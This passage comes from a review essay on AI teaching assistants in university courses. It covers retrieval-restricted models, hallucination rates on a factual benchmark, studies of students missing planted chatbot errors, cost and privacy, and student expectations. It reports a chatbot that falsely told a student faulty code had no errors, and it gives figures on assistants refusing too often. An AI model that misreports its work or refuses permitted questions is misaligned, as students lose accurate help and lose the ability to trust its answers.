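*An Explication and Classroom Field Study*, by Bailenson, You and colleagues at Stanford, compared supplying the model with the material and restricting it to that material. Their assistant, VHIL-E, draws on about 2.3 million words from two decades of work by the university's Virtual Human Interaction Lab. They tested several versions three times each on 231 multiple-choice questions from the lab's lecture course. These are the results when the search returned five passages of equal length.

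| What the model could use | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 69.0% | 88.3% |
| The retrieved passages only | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Both, with priority for the passages | 87.2% | 89.5% |

This comes closest to covering all four combinations, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in generation, and OpenAI has not published their sizes. Without the course material, the weaker model was 19 points behind. When the models had only the material to go on, they were about equally accurate, since the passages made up for what the weaker model didn't know. This does not support premise 3, because the weaker model was not more accurate than the stronger one.

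GPT-5 scored more than 5 points lower with the restriction than when it could use both sources. When the search missed the relevant passage, the restricted version couldn't use what GPT-5 had learned in training. A multiple-choice test can't show whether the restriction reduces made-up answers, because the model only picks from a list.

In the field study, students spent eight successive weeks of autumn 2025 questioning the version that could use both sources, each week until it gave an answer they could prove wrong. In the tenth week, each student chose the worst of their eight wrong answers and put the same question to the restricted version. Both versions ran on GPT-5. The 89 students judged 62 of the answers from the first version to be egregious hallucinations, compared with 29 from the restricted one. In this comparison, the same model made more than twice as many serious errors when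 it could use its general knowledge.

The published test statistics show that only the freer version hallucinated on 37 questions, only the restricted version on 4, both on 25, and neither on 23. But the freer version had already failed on these questions, and there was no matching eight-week search for questions that the restricted version would get wrong, so the split was bound to favour the restricted version.

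A second attempt can also go better by luck. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of models' shortfall came from tasks a model got wrong on only some tries. If the students had asked the freer version their questions again, it would presumably have corrected some of its own errors, but the study didn't test this. It also doesn't report how many of the restricted version's 60 acceptable answers were refusals. The restriction very likely reduces hallucination, but by less than half in ordinary use, and also narrows the range of questions the assistant can answer.

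The restricted version still failed on a third of these difficult questions. For the next run of the course, Bailenson and colleagues plan to try showing students the retrieved passages without a language model to summarise them. Students would then read only what the lab has published or taught. This comes closer to giving only correct answers than any small model that rewords its sources, and model size no longer matters because no model writes the answer.

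### How often large models guess

A model's tendency to guess is easiest to see when the model has no documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

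The company's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The rate excludes right answers and is roughly g in the formula above, the chance that a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. This means that, of the questions it didn't get right, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 59% wrongly and declined to answer or was partly right on the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

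All four are leading commercial models, so being large does not condemn a model to guessing.

How many wrong answers this produces also depends on how much a model knows. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score N, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the hallucination rate h, this gives the share of right answers:

right = (N + h) ÷ (1 + h).

Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, for a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, for a net score of 48. Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers, but on the scoring from the first section it is the better choice only if L is below about 0.5, meaning that a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right one does good. Most teachers would probably set L higher than that for students who cannot check the answers.

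The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's progress to fewer hallucinations. These changes suggest that developers can train models to guess less. Kalai and colleagues argued that the main tests should stop rewarding guesses, and Artificial Analysis has taken a small step in that direction by basing 5% of its general ranking on not hallucinating.

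Very small models vary just as much. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters from the Chinese group OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the original test in September 2026, at 1%. It got that rate by declining nearly every question, so it is weak support for premise 3. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives its net score as −1. By the formula, a model with that score and a 1% hallucination rate answers at most about 1 question in 100 correctly.

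Other models below 2 billion parameters seldom abstain. Qwen3.5 0.8B has a net score of −89, so it answers at least 89 of every 100 questions wrongly and at most 5 or 6 correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a score of −85 for MiniCPM-V 4.6, which has 1.3 billion parameters and comes from the same group as the cautious MiniCPM5-1B. Without course documents, a model this small knows so few of the answers that it either almost always abstains or is almost always wrong.

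Larger models seem to know more, but they do not necessarily guess less. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led in accuracy because of its number of parameters and the computing power used to train it, whereas Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it hallucinated less. Two G9v3 models whose names suggest 3 billion and 39 billion parameters had similar hallucination rates, at 12% and 13% respectively.

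An older experiment shows how training can make a model guess without changing its size. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) put trivia questions to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They kept its correct answers, replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", and trained the model further on the result, so that it learned to abstain when it didn't know the answer. Then they trained another copy of the same model on a list made from the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model. The list included facts the smaller model had never learned, so the training rewarded it for answering where it could only guess.

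They tested both copies on 17,524 new questions. After five rounds of training, these were the results.

| The 7-billion model trained on | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answers | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 | 6.1% |
| The larger model's answers | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 | 13.2% |

Averaged over the five rounds, the second copy gave 125% more wrong answers and 11% more right ones. The first copy's results give some support to OpenAI's suggestion that a small model can recognise its limits, provided its training matches its knowledge. But many small models are now trained on the answers of much larger ones, and by this reasoning they may learn to answer as confidently as the larger model without having its knowledge. The experiment used only trivia questions and two sizes of a 2023 model, so it shows a mechanism but not how today's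 small models behave.

In a course, the guessing rate matters most for arbitrary facts such as deadlines, which no model can answer from memory (u = 1). If the search misses the relevant passage for one deadline question in ten, then at the rates on AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 6 wrong deadlines per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Argon about 0.4. An instruction to abstain should lower both figures, and the search may fail more or less often than assumed here. Still, for a teacher who wants few invented deadlines, a model's guessing rate is a better criterion than its parameter count.

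This evidence does not support premise 3 as a general rule. Small models given good material can come close to large ones in accuracy. A few small models rarely guess, but so do some large models, which also contain far more knowledge. No one has yet compared a small and a large model on the same course documents, with the same instruction to abstain, while counting both errors and refusals. Small models could therefore still have a modest advantage in copying short stored answers.

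### Cost, privacy and running the model locally

The other reasons for choosing a small model don't depend on premise 3. Cost is the easiest to estimate. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. If a question and its retrieved passages take 2,000 tokens and the answer takes 260, each answer costs about 2.6 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.7 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol.

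The 2,173 questions that Jill Watson received in one semester would cost about $57 or $14 to answer. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $144. Running several steps for each question, as Jill Watson does, would multiply these figures, but the cost for a single course would still be small compared with a teaching assistant's pay. If 30,000 students at a university each asked 100 questions a year, the answers would cost about $80,000 or $20,000 at the same prices, without reasoning. At that scale, running a small model on the university's own machines may well save money, depending on the cost of the hardware and the staff to run it.

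Katharakis and colleagues ran their models on consumer-grade graphics cards or the institution's own servers, and they expect large savings in energy and carbon emissions. That is reasonable because a model with fewer active parameters does less computation per token, but they did not measure energy use.

Privacy is the stronger argument, because students' questions reveal a good deal about them, including what they have failed to understand. If every part of the assistant runs on the university's computers, no outside company receives those questions. Katharakis and colleagues ran the language models locally but used an OpenAI encoder for the search. Because the encoder processes every question, a working assistant of that design would send them all to OpenAI. Universities can avoid this by running an open encoder on their own computers too.

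A local model also stays the same until the university replaces it, so a teacher who has tested the answers in August can expect the same behaviour in October. A university with powerful enough machines can run any open model, including a large one. But choosing a local model means accepting a weaker one. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the best open model trailed the overall leader by 12 points on its general ranking, up from 3 in the previous edition. The top open model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, MiniCPM5-2B, scored 15 in the same month that GPT-6 Astra scored 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The ranking covers coding and science as well as factual knowledge, so it exaggerates the difference for someone who only needs a syllabus reworded.

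Universities can try to close the gap by training a small model further on their own course, as Katharakis and colleagues intend to do. Kahl and colleagues warn that a model trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples may repeat memorised answers. That may be harmless for definitions, but it would be a problem for deadlines, because last year's dates would be in the model's parameters, where staff cannot correct them as easily as in a document.

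## Whether students notice wrong answers, and what the errors do

Premise 1, that a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, depends heavily on premise 2, that students will not catch it.

To catch an error, a student needs a reason to doubt the answer, such as wording that sounds unsure or content that conflicts with something the student already knows.

### Why confident wording persuades

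People are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to understand. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, call this the fluency-truth effect and think it helps chatbots' errors go unnoticed. Judging by fluency works fairly well with teachers, because someone who explains a topic clearly usually understands it, but it works badly with a language model, whose false sentences are as fluent as its true ones.

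*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the study, 301 adults in the United States were each given 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics. For each question, they read the model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

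Readers of the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer the higher estimated chance of being correct about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the models' wording did not convey.

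Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and readers trusted them more than versions of 24 to 34 words. With the long versions, readers ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw just the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

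On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, 82% of which agreed with the model's. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so scepticism alone did not help people who didn't know the subject.

Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy were bound to look overconfident. But that doesn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, but there is little reason to think readers have become much better at this since.

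Explanations can help when the reader can check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right and found the right answer in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With an AI-written explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Participants who read the explanations scored 72.5% overall, higher than the AI's own score of 60% (calculated from these figures).

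Participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected on the LSAT reasoning questions, even though such questions usually contain everything a careful reader needs to find the faulty step. A student who asks what a p-value is has nothing in the question to check the answer against.

### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how learners handle a chatbot's errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it into a learning environment like that of Coursera, an online course platform. For each topic, they programmed the chatbot to make a specific factual error relevant to what the learners were studying.

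The 177 participants were college students and other adults. As they worked through practice problems, they could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook, and search the web. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for using it.

On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The errors therefore reduced the share of problems learners got right by between half and three-fifths.

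Some learners may have noticed an error and not reported it, although the button and the bonus should have kept that number small. But students in an ordinary course have no bonus for finding mistakes and nobody reminding them to look, so the 15% could easily be lower there.

The study was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not rely on random assignment alone to make the groups comparable. They used statistical methods to estimate how much of the difference the errors caused. Other differences between the groups may have contributed, but a gap of at least 30 points on the same problems would be hard to explain by those differences alone.

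Practice accuracy also measures only the immediate effect of an error. A learner who takes a wrong formula from the chatbot will get the next problem wrong, whatever they remember a week later. However, Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to succeed. A student who follows the chatbot's method and fails may conclude that statistics is too hard for them.

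Interviews and surveys helped explain why learners missed so many errors. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for experts to save time, but beginners notice few conflicts, and some of those come from their own misconceptions. Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better, particularly when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

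People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Practice accuracy fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Stevens News does not explain the difference between women and men.

Tiffany Li suggests that teachers might withhold chatbots while students first learn a concept and introduce them later, for example when students prepare for a test. That would reduce the harm, but it would also remove the assistant when students have the most questions. If a teacher wants an assistant in the first week anyway, the experiment is a good reason to choose a cautious one.

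### Shorter answers and constant doubt

The same team then tried two modified versions of the chatbot that might help learners catch errors, one that gave shorter answers and one that always expressed uncertainty (*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues, 2026).

Learners who used the brief version were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, probably because a gap between two steps is easier to see with less text around it. But they did not consult other sources more often, and learners need another source to catch a wrong fact, even when it is stated briefly.

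The chatbot version that always expressed doubt made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Attaching "I may be wrong" to every answer doesn't show learners which answers are wrong, and learners who trust everything less will also ignore some good answers. Li and colleagues recommend making the warning more credible and keeping learners working on the material even when they stop using the chatbot.

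Steyvers and colleagues showed participants explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a more informative signal of confidence, they then kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, participants' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. ChatGMP's students had similarly wanted it to show how certain it was.

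Neither shortening answers nor expressing doubt depends on the size of the model. A teacher can tell a large model to answer in two sentences, which removes some of the persuasive effect of a long answer. Getting useful expressions of doubt is harder, because the assistant needs a confidence estimate that is lower when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

### A fallible partner in physics

A physics trial seems to show the opposite. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, told students that an AI "Peer" could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly and that they should treat it as a fellow student, not an authority. Students who discussed their mistakes with it then scored 10.5 percentage points higher on a test than a control group.

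The 165 participants were halfway through an introductory university course. They first took a 30-question test on Newtonian mechanics, designed to reveal common misconceptions. The website then told everyone which answers were wrong and asked them to explain their reasoning for each. Students in the treatment group discussed each of these questions with the AI for three rounds, while those in the control group talked to an AI about a historical figure in physics. Finally, everyone took a second test on the same concepts.

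After excluding students who failed an attention check or rushed the second test, Weijers and colleagues had 70 students in the treatment group and 71 in the control group. Scores rose from 50.7% to 73.2% in the treatment group and from 51.5% to 62.7% in the control group. Since the groups differed mainly in what they discussed, the treatment group's larger gain is good evidence that talking about the mistakes helped.

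It isn't evidence that the warning helped. Every student received it, so no group shows what the same conversations would have achieved without it.

The 40% figure is also misleading about the conversations, because it comes from a separate check in which GPT-4o took the first test itself and got 59% right. When GPT-4o talked to the students, its prompt contained the correct answer to each question. Six physics graduate students graded all 822 conversations and found at least one definitely false statement in nearly 20% of them. GPT-4o explained the key concept inaccurately in 11%.

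Students accepted the AI's explanation in most conversations. In 6% of conversations, the student accepted it and appeared to learn the concept incorrectly. The key concept was inaccurate in 11%, so students may have resisted close to half of the most serious errors, although the graders could judge only from what the students typed.

Surprisingly, students did about equally well on the matching test question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly or wrongly. Weijers and colleagues suggest that discussing the concept mattered more than the quality of the explanation. They may be right, but 11% of 822 is only about 90 conversations, so the share of right answers is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and more if several conversations came from the same students. A loss of 5 or 10 points might not have shown up, though one as large as in the statistics lesson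 probably would have.

### Why the two results are compatible

The statistics lesson and the physics trial answer different questions.

| | Statistics lesson | Physics trial |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 177 college students and other adults, learning the basics | 141 students, halfway through a physics course |
| Source of the errors | Planted by the researchers on the point being studied | The model's own, although it had the correct answer |
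| What learners heard | Report any problem, for a small bonus | The AI can be wrong on up to 40% of questions |
| Comparison group | A chatbot without errors | A conversation about physics history |
| Measure | Accuracy on practice problems | A test straight afterwards |
| Result | 25–30%, against 60–66% | 73.2%, against 62.7% |

Li and colleagues compared wrong help with right help, while Weijers and colleagues compared imperfect help with no help on the physics. Help can be worth having on average even if each error does real damage. Suppose 80% of the physics conversations were sound and 20% counted as wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −L, as before, the average value of a conversation is 0.8 − 0.2L, which is positive for any L below 4. The trial would therefore have found a benefit even if a wrong conversation did three times as much harm as a sound one did good.

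The tasks also gave learners different chances to protect themselves from errors. The physics students knew that their first answer was wrong, had just explained their reasoning, and were talking to a model that steered them towards the right option. The model's mistakes tended to be in its argument, so students could still reach the correct conclusion. In statistics, the error was in what learners needed for the next problem.

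The warning probably explains less. The statistics learners were invited to look for errors and paid for finding them, which is arguably stronger than a warning, and they still missed most of the errors.

### Feedback that is always wrong

Two experiments in mathematics compare wrong help with less help. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners 12 problems and randomly assigned them to four groups: accurate feedback, feedback that was wrong half the time, feedback that was always wrong, and no feedback.

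Learners who always received wrong feedback and learners who received accurate feedback both improved significantly more than those who received none. The always-wrong group was also more confused and took longer. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the mistakes and so worked harder on the problems. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, which fits the pattern in statistics.

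The half-wrong group did not show the same significant gain. This may be due to chance, since each group had about 63 people, but a source that is sometimes right may also be harder to deal with than one that is always wrong. Real course assistants are right most of the time, so we can learn little about them from the always-wrong group.

In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), participants practised high-school mathematics with different kinds of help and then solved similar problems alone. Those who saw AI explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer. An explanation with an arithmetic error can still show how to set up the problem, and a learner can redo the arithmetic.

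### What a warning does by itself

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* describes an experiment in Tokyo that separated the effect of a warning from the effect of real errors. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief ran it in autumn 2025 with seven classes of 12- and 13-year-olds, and analysed data from 252 pupils. The pupils solved systems of linear equations with a computer tutor, in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback.

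Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The rest read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. The notice appeared three times. Maddox made no mistakes in either version, because programmers had written all of his messages in advance.

Pupils with the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, 45% more than the 0.75 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they made errors or how long they took. Cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test, so there are no results on learning.

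The warned pupils may have asked for more hints because they were thinking harder and wanted to compare messages. But the hints came from Maddox, the source they had just learned to doubt, and a pupil who took the warning seriously might instead have checked the textbook or worked out the step alone. The warning could also have made pupils less sure of themselves, or some may have been clicking through hints to get the answer.

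The result shows that even a short warning can change what students do. There were no errors to catch, so it doesn't show that a warning makes students better at catching them. A teacher who puts "this assistant can make mistakes" above the chat window can't assume that the warning will prevent a wrong deadline from doing harm.

### The errors students say they catch

In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students, who should be better prepared than most. They asked the students to give examples of hallucinations they had seen, and to explain how they had identified them and why they thought models hallucinate.

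Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems concerned false or non-existent sources. Invented facts were the next most common problem. One student asked for a scientist's biography, checked it, and found that some of the dates and achievements were wrong. Others described Arduino code (for small programmable circuit boards) that looked correct but didn't run.

A student can find all of these errors by searching for the source, looking up the date or running the code. Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that such errors are probably common in students' accounts because they are easy to check. Like an error log, the survey cannot measure how many errors students missed.

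Another 14% of the comments were about incomplete, overly general or irrelevant answers. Students evidently count an irrelevant answer as a hallucination even when it is true, whereas Caccavale and colleagues did not count ChatGMP's unrelated replies as hallucinations. Students also notice this kind of failure without outside help, at least when they know what they asked for.

When students were asked how they identify hallucinations, 46% of their comments mentioned some form of verification. The other 54% described impressions, such as an answer that seemed illogical or unexpected, or that explained a simple thing at great length. Some students recognised that a chatbot can be convincing even when it is wrong, but students who rely on impressions will miss convincing errors.

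Of the comments about verification, 70% described checking against another source, such as the professor's slides or a textbook. The other 30% described asking the same model again, for instance to explain further or give a source. An answer that changes each time is a useful sign of guessing, but a consistent answer may still be wrong, like the quartile error that GPT-4 repeated for about half of the class in Munich.

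Premise 2 is therefore largely true for beginners who ask about facts or concepts they cannot check. It is much weaker when students can test the answer themselves, as with code, arithmetic or a logical argument. Teachers can make answers easier to check by having the assistant cite the page it used, although many students will not look at it.

### What one wrong answer costs

An error can end a student's work on an exercise. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an experiment with an exercise chosen because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. The chatbot failed several times to correct faulty code, then told one participant that the code had no errors. The participant closed the session. Admitting that it could not solve the problem would at least have left the exercise open.

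The statistics lesson allows a rough estimate of L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the good of a right one. Practice accuracy was about 35 points lower with wrong answers than with right ones. If a right answer improves accuracy by g points compared with no answer, then

L = 35 ÷ g − 1.

The study had no group without a chatbot, so g is unknown. If g was 20 points, L is 0.75, meaning a wrong answer did three-quarters as much harm as a right one did good. If g was 10 points, L is 2.5, and if it was 5 points, L is 6. The mathematics experiments suggest that L was zero or below in their settings, since learners who got wrong help did at least as well as those who got less help.

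For beginners, g may be small. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people with little prior knowledge did not reliably learn more from an explanation than from seeing the correct answer alone, although they rated the explanations as more effective. Everyone in that comparison saw the correct answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of leaving a question unanswered. It does suggest that beginners may gain less from a good explanation than it seems and still be fully affected by a bad one.

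The average loss across a class also depends on how common errors are. Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 7% of GPT-4's comments. If every error did as much damage as a planted one, average practice accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points (7% of 35). Most real errors are probably less damaging, because researchers put the planted ones where learners could hardly avoid them. The students who know least are likely to bear most of the loss.

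The balance is different for questions about deadlines. A right answer saves the student a minute or two with the syllabus, whereas a wrong one can lose them the marks for a whole assignment. L could well be in the tens, and a refusal that names the right page of the syllabus leaves the student hardly any worse off, so premise 1 is plainly true here.

### When a refusal or an irrelevant answer costs more

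Premise 1 is weakest when the student can easily detect an error and has no other source of help. A student stuck on a program at midnight may get a suggestion with a faulty line, run it, and see where it fails, whereas a refusal would leave them stuck. Similarly, a calculation that uses the right method can help even if one multiplication is wrong.

An irrelevant answer can be worse than a refusal. It wastes time, as it did in ChatGMP's audits, and a student who doesn't notice that it's irrelevant may draw a false conclusion from a true statement.

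A refusal can also lead to an error elsewhere. Suppose the assistant refuses a kind of question that it would get wrong 20% of the time, and students instead ask a public chatbot that gets it wrong 30% of the time. Every 100 refusals then replace 20 wrong answers with 30. Refusing protects students only if they then go to a better source, such as the textbook or a teacher.

Wrong answers are also a minority of current assistants' failures. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up, most of them running on Claude models. An AI judge, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 45 conversations, found incorrect content in 10.1% of the 900. In 53.8%, the chatbot skipped a step required by the teacher's instructions, and in 27.1% it gave the user too much information at once.

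Excessive refusals and unanswered questions each occurred in less than 10% of the conversations. These figures show how common the failures are, not how much harm each one does. For example, a single false definition might do harm, while a skipped introduction may do none.

Liu and colleagues also tested added instructions meant to prevent the six most common failures, with 200 college students playing the intended users. Incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%, and overload from 39.7% to 7.6%. However, the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave away an answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. Even if those answers were correct, a student who reads the solution before trying the problem loses the practice.

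## What students expect as public chatbots improve

Premise 5, that students will use the assistant anyway, fits the Danish audit better than it fits most courses. Groups that chose ChatGMP for the audit had little alternative, since no public chatbot has information about Pharma A/S. In other courses, a student who dislikes the assistant can usually open ChatGPT instead.

### Why an unchanged assistant can seem worse

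How satisfied people are with a tool depends partly on what they expected from it. A simple model for a five-point scale is

rating = 3 + (Q − E),

where Q is the quality of the answers and E is the quality the student expected. If Q is 6 and the student expected 5, the rating is 4. After a year with a better public chatbot, the same student may expect 7, and the same answers then get a 2. A steady rating can also hide an improvement if expectations have risen as fast as quality.

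Caccavale and colleagues believe that expectations of ChatGMP rose in this way. For a study published in 2024, they interviewed students about having an AI assistant in their course, and one said it "should definitely be better than what ChatGPT is now". They report that students in 2025 often said ChatGMP was not as good as ChatGPT.

The 2024 remark shows that at least one student was already using ChatGPT as the standard, and that standard rises with every new release. The 2025 remarks are harder to assess because the developers don't print them. Only one printed comment names ChatGPT, and that student complimented ChatGMP for sounding more like a real person. Another student, probably also comparing ChatGMP with a public chatbot, found it harder to prompt "than what i am used to" because it forgot the previous question.

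Most of ChatGMP's ratings rose between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Students became more willing to recommend it and more confident that it was the future of the exercise (4.44, up from 3.92). Expectations may still have risen without lowering the ratings, because the developers added more stored answers in the meantime, which may have raised Q.

The sharp fall in ratings came in the crossover, with six students who had taken part in real audits. ChatGPT or their jobs may have raised their expectations. They may also have asked harder questions than earlier groups and so received worse answers. The teacher who played the company also found them more challenging. A different group took part in a later year, so the ratings do not show whether the fall came from higher expectations or from the change of students.

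The spring 2026 run gives some evidence against a simple version of the developers' explanation, that familiarity with public chatbots made a course assistant disappointing. Of the 13 survey respondents who audited the upgraded ChatGMP, 10 used AI every day or almost every day, compared with 13 of the 25 who had a teacher. Yet Caccavale and colleagues report an average happiness of 4.69 for ChatGMP and 4.56 for the teachers. The ChatGMP group had chosen the chatbot and thought better of AI in general, so this is only a hint that frequent AI users can be happy with a course assistant that runs on a recent model.

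In Munich, Herklotz and colleagues found that students' earlier use of ChatGPT did not affect how useful they considered the exam feedback. But GPT-4 wrote that feedback, so students used to ChatGPT had no obvious reason to be disappointed.

### How many students have a public chatbot to compare with

The developers also say that students in 2024 were not yet used to public chatbots, which is only partly true of engineering students elsewhere. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) found that 45.1% were regular or heavy users by 2024, and another 17.7% had used chatbots irregularly. More than half used them instead of a search engine, and about as many used them instead of textbooks and similar resources.

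More recent surveys show that many students have used generative AI, but often only occasionally. In *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (2026), which covered two open online courses, 76% and 82% of respondents had used generative AI at least once, and most of these users named ChatGPT. Only 10% and 19% used it weekly or almost weekly. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), 80% of students had used ChatGPT for data science tasks.

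*Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026) describes a course in which only 23 of 68 students used chatbots for their assignments, and most of those 23 used them lightly. Many students will judge the course assistant against ChatGPT, but a teacher can't assume that the whole class will.

### A course where half the students never used the assistant

The best evidence of disappointed expectations comes from Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*. In autumn 2024, they gave a graduate programming course in South Korea an assistant that ran on GPT-4o mini and searched the lecture slides, practice code and lecture transcripts. The 472 participating students answered surveys before, during and after the 14 weeks, rating from 1 to 5 how helpful they expected the assistant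 to be and then how helpful they had found it.

| Questions the student asked | Students | Helpfulness expected | Helpfulness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 6 | 3.50 | 3.66 |
| 18 to 99 | 53 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| 5 to 17 | 69 | 3.56 | 3.77 |
| 1 to 4 | 107 | 3.72 | 3.26 |
| None | 237 | Not reported | Not reported |

Half the students never used the assistant, and 59 students asked 78% of the questions. Among those who used it, the lightest users had expected the most and were the only group whose rating fell. Kweon and colleagues suggest that the assistant had not met these students' expectations. They may also have happened to get poor answers to their first questions, which would explain why they rated the assistant lower and stopped using it early, whatever they had expected.

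The same light users trusted the assistant slightly more at the end (3.42) than they had expected to (3.23). They apparently stopped using it because it didn't help them enough rather than because they had lost confidence in its answers, so accuracy alone may not be enough to keep students using an assistant.

The complaints of more frequent users show that expectations can matter even when quality is the same. Slowness was the most common complaint, with 22 reports, compared with 10 for hallucinated or incorrect answers, even though the assistant took about as long as ChatGPT to answer the same prompts. Kweon and colleagues think the assistant seemed slow because it showed nothing until the answer was complete, whereas ChatGPT displays its words as it produces them. Some students also felt that the answers kept too closely to the course material, although a restricted assistant is meant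 to do this.

Students with no coding experience asked the assistant 62 questions on average, while advanced programmers asked 4.5. The students who relied on it most were therefore the least able to spot its errors, which is a good reason to keep it accurate even if half the class ignores it. Kweon and colleagues do not report where the other half asked their questions.

### When students can choose

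An astronomy course at Ohio State University let students use any chatbot they liked. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*, Ting and O'Briain (2025) describe AstroTutor, an assistant that searched the lecture notes, guided students with hints and ended every reply with a question. Of the 10 students who reported their use, 9 used ChatGPT and 8 used AstroTutor.

In their reports, students said they tended to ask AstroTutor about theory and ChatGPT about code. They thought AstroTutor hallucinated less, but still went to general chatbots for more direct answers. They earned bonus points for the reports and submitted them to the teacher who had built AstroTutor, so they may have exaggerated how much they used and liked it.

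In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant's style affects switching. They randomly assigned students in an introductory Python course to four versions of an assistant, all running on GPT-4o. Two versions gave brief explanations and two only asked guiding questions. In each pair, one version could see the problem and the student's code, and the other could not.

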